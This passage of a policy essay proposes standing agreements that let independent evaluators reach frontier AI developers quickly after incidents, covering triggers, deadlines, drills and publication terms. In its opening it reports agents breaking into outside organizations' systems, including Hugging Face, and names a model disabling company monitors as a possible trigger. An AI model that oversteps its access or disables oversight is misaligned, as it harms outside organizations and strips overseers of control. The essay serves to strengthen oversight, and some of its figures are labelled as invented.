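A trigger has to be specific enough that the developer can't spend a week disputing whether it has been met. A good one might be "a model gains unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems." It would have covered five incidents that Charnock and colleagues list from 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organizations, and one of Meta's models compromised another company.

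That wording would miss a model that disables the company's monitors but stays within its systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest further triggers, such as evidence that a safety control has failed, major increases in capability, and changes to agents' permissions. Failed controls deserve emergency treatment. Capability increases and permission changes are so frequent that treating each one as an emergency would overwhelm a small evaluator, so scheduled reviews suit them better.

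Many triggers are visible only from inside the company, and the company may be slow to notice them, as OpenAI was in July. The duty should therefore begin as soon as the developer suspects that a trigger has occurred. The evaluator should also be able to invoke the clause by citing outside evidence, such as a victim's public report. To prevent frivolous use, the contract could limit the evaluator to two such requests a year. If the sides disagree, the question should go to a named safety executive within a day and to the board's safety committee within two.

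The deadlines below are invented, but they fit the timetable that follows.

| Time after the trigger | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | Stop automatic deletion and copy the relevant records |
| 24 hours | Tell the evaluator and name a contact |
| 48 hours | Sign the task order, or refuse in writing with a reason |
| 5 days | Give the evaluator working access |

The developer's best argument against deadlines set in hours is that its engineers will be busy containing the incident. The early duties therefore require little work from them, and the company's own lawyers would want records preserved anyway. Words such as "promptly" would give engineers more flexibility, but the evaluator would be unable to show that the developer was late. The agreement needs an exception for orders from courts or the police, and the evaluator should be able to see any such order if the law allows.

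### Which employees may talk

A developer can list the employees who may speak to evaluators, or let everyone speak and list the subjects they must avoid. Naming employees protects them, but the second approach lets evaluators hear from someone management overlooked. Open permission alone won't guarantee candor, though, because employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluators can't see, as Charnock and colleagues warn.

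For emergencies, the agreement could let everyone who worked on the models or systems involved answer questions within the task order's scope, and require the developer to make people in certain roles available within 24 hours. Subjects such as unannounced products would stay off limits. If the developer must attest to what employees said, as in Apollo's agreement, it should have two business days to do so, after which the evaluator may report that the developer did not respond.

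### Renewal and termination

Access that ends with each project defeats the purpose of a standing agreement, but it is common for evaluators other than the largest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined the published terms of access programs that African AI projects had used. None offered long-term access that renewed automatically, so researchers had to reapply.

Automatic renewal avoids a gap when both sides are busy, but it also preserves bad terms. An expiry date makes both sides review the terms, but the contract could lapse shortly before an incident. A yearly renewal could be a reasonable compromise if either side may reopen up to two clauses with 90 days' notice and the old wording stays in force until they agree on the new.

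Both sides need to be able to end the agreement. The 30 days' notice suggested earlier for embedded evaluators would work here too, but any trigger that occurs before the agreement ends should stay covered until the evaluator has published its report. Otherwise a developer could give notice right after an incident, and the agreement could end before the report is published. The agreement should also end automatically if a frontier developer buys the evaluator.

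Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that is more generous to the developer, who could block publication of the findings but would still have to disclose the engagement's purpose and dates. They acknowledge that this would keep adverse findings from the public. The clause may be worth accepting for a first pilot with a nervous company, but it would do serious harm in an emergency agreement because the developer would have the most reason to use it when the findings were worst.

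### The timetable again

Without a standing agreement, the invented nonprofit took 50 days to get a working key, even with the middle reviews running in parallel. A standing agreement replaces the NDA, the security review and the contract negotiation with a 2-day task order. Technical setup still takes 10 days, or 3 if engineers have rehearsed it. The table assumes the evaluator applies on the first day of a 14-day testing window.

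| Arrangement | Days until access | Days left for testing |
|---|---|---|
| No standing agreement | 50 | None |
| 2-day task order, 10-day setup | 12 | 2 |
| 2-day task order, 3-day setup | 5 | 9 |

The legal preparation saves 38 days and the rehearsal only 7, but those 7 days extend testing from two days to nine. This makes the difference in whether testing is worth doing, because the UK institute allows one to two weeks for its automated tests, which might just fit into nine days but not two. If the lawyers treat the task order as a new contract and spend 10 days on it, only one day is left for testing, even with the rehearsal.

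These figures cover only the time until testing ends, and the public still has to wait for the report. Suppose the evaluator tests until day 14 and spends five days writing. A confidentiality review of 10 business days takes another 14 calendar days, so the report comes out on day 33, 19 days after the model's release. Without a deadline, a developer could spend 60 days on the review and delay publication until day 79. That delay of 46 days would be slightly longer than the 45 days that the standing agreement and the rehearsal had saved.

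Customers would benefit from a warning on release day, so the agreement could allow a one-page summary with a two-day review. The evaluator would test from day 6 to day 11 and write the summary on day 12, and the developer would review it on days 13 and 14. Testing for the full report could continue meanwhile. The developer may object that early results are often wrong, so the summary should contain only findings that the evaluator has reproduced.

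### A yearly drill

Engineers need to try a 3-day setup before anyone can know whether it is realistic. Charnock and colleagues note that earlier assessments can expose problems with permissions and coordination before an incident does. A drill could be designed to expose such problems.

In a yearly drill, an organizer at the developer would place an invented set of agent transcripts, containing 20 marked messages, in the company's ordinary logs and then declare a trigger. The evaluator would send a task order, the lawyers would sign it, and the engineers would create accounts for people on the cleared list. The drill would end when the evaluator runs a query and retrieves the marked messages. If the evaluator finds only 12, the records package is incomplete, and both sides can fix it before a real trigger.

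Executives should know which month the drill will happen, but the lawyers and engineers shouldn't know the day. Charnock and colleagues say unannounced inspections are normal in nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and British food hygiene, but warn that vetting and supervision make them expensive for AI developers. A standing agreement would already have covered the vetting. The company could still postpone the drill once if it fell during a real emergency.

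Three measures would show most of what matters. The results here are invented.

| Measure | Target | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours from trigger to first successful query | 120 or fewer | 264 | 112 |
| Named staff still available | At least 80% | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Clauses that someone reopened | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The evaluator should break down the total hours by task. If 200 of the first year's 264 hours went on creating accounts, a better contract wouldn't have helped much. The share of listed staff who are still available measures how quickly the list goes out of date, and the evaluator should also check whether the missing people had skills that nobody else has. Reopened clauses show which parts of the master contract the lawyers never fully settled. Having no reopened clauses could also mean that the exercise was too easy, so the scenario should change each year.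 One year it might involve a break-in at another company, and the next a model that only employees use.

Publishing the three numbers would reveal no secrets, and over several years they would provide some of the evidence, with dates, that outsiders now lack. But a drill measures readiness much better than willingness, because a developer risks little by signing a task order when it knows the incident is fake.

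### Objections

A crisis may be very different from the one the lawyers imagined. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, a contract promising "use of the models involved" would have conflicted with OpenAI's decision to encrypt the main one. But most of the contract doesn't depend on the details of the incident. The parties would already have settled the liability cap and the staff checks, so they could spend their time on how to run the encrypted model safely.

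The developer can still refuse or terminate, as Gyges complained about Anthropic. A standing agreement can't prevent this, but it makes refusal harder to excuse. A company that declines a new request can cite scheduling or unfinished paperwork, whereas one that breaks a signed duty has to explain itself to its board and probably to reporters. This will influence a company that cares about its reputation, but may have little effect on others.

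The risk of locking in weak publication rights is more serious. The ban in Transluce's pilot on publishing results about internal-only models may be tolerable for six weeks. In a standing agreement, it would prevent an evaluator from publishing what it learned by testing an unreleased model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the public would learn very little even if the emergency clause worked perfectly.

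An evaluator can guard against this with a clause that gives it any better publication terms the developer later grants to a competing evaluator. The developer would have to disclose those terms, which it may resist. If the developer won't offer at least confidentiality review for emergencies, the evaluator should sign the security, staffing and liability terms and leave publication to each task order. Negotiating publication during a crisis will take time, but the evaluator has more bargaining power while the developer needs a credible investigation than it would have during years under a bad permanent clause. At a minimum, the evaluator should insist on what Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

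Standing agreements also favor established evaluators. A developer that can bring in METR within an hour has little reason to spend 50 days on a newcomer, and the newcomer can't build the record it needs to compete. Developers could reserve one place in each yearly drill for an evaluator they haven't used before, which would give it a security review and some experience without putting a real investigation at risk. Established evaluators could also take on staff from smaller groups as contractors. They will still have some advantage, but that may be acceptable in exchange for faster access if each developer has agreements with at least two or three organizations.

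Finally, the delay may come from a developer that doesn't want to be examined. Better paperwork won't change that, but a standing agreement can help reveal it. If a company says it supports outside testing but leaves a fair draft unsigned for a year, with no launch or incident to distract it, an overworked legal department is a much less convincing excuse. Willing companies also have a commercial reason to sign. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the Hugging Face incident "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and a faster investigation might reduce both.

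### Legal duties and shared templates

A law can remove the developer's freedom to refuse, which no voluntary contract can do. The European code already commits its signatories to outside evaluation in most cases. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, according to Charnock and colleagues. A yearly audit wouldn't necessarily give anyone the right to enter a company in the week after an incident, and the auditor would still need a contract.

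The advocacy group Disclose.io reviewed ten state AI bills in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) and found that all regulate developers, but none provides a safe harbor for security research that uses AI. A developer under pressure from such a bill might restrict suspicious accounts more aggressively, including those of honest testers. A standing agreement would therefore still need its liability and safe-harbor clauses.

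Shared templates, by contrast, cost little, and a newcomer can use them on its first day, but nobody has to sign them. Drafters could start from the contract excerpts from OpenAI and from NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, which provides standard wording for one of the agency's AI testing programs. The NIST text preserves whistleblowers' right to report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" and includes a notice to participants that outside contractors will be involved. A private agreement could copy both provisions.

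METR's pilot with four developers suggests that competitors can accept similar terms. A single statement about redactions in its Frontier Risk Report covers all four. But METR was a trusted partner running a voluntary exercise, so the result is weaker evidence of what a company would accept during a scandal.

| | Standing agreement | Legal duty | Shared template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer refuse? | Yes, with some embarrassment | Not lawfully | Yes |
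| Who gains most? | Evaluators that have signed one | Evaluators the law recognizes | Newcomers |
| What still takes time? | Task order and setup | Contract, security review and setup | Negotiating exceptions, security review and setup |

These three approaches work better together. A government could require each frontier developer to hold standing agreements with at least two independent evaluators, report its drill results, and explain any departure from a public template. Developers would keep some choice over whom they let in, and evaluators wouldn't have to rely on developers' goodwill. The template's publication clause would then matter a great deal, because a weak one would spread to every company at once.
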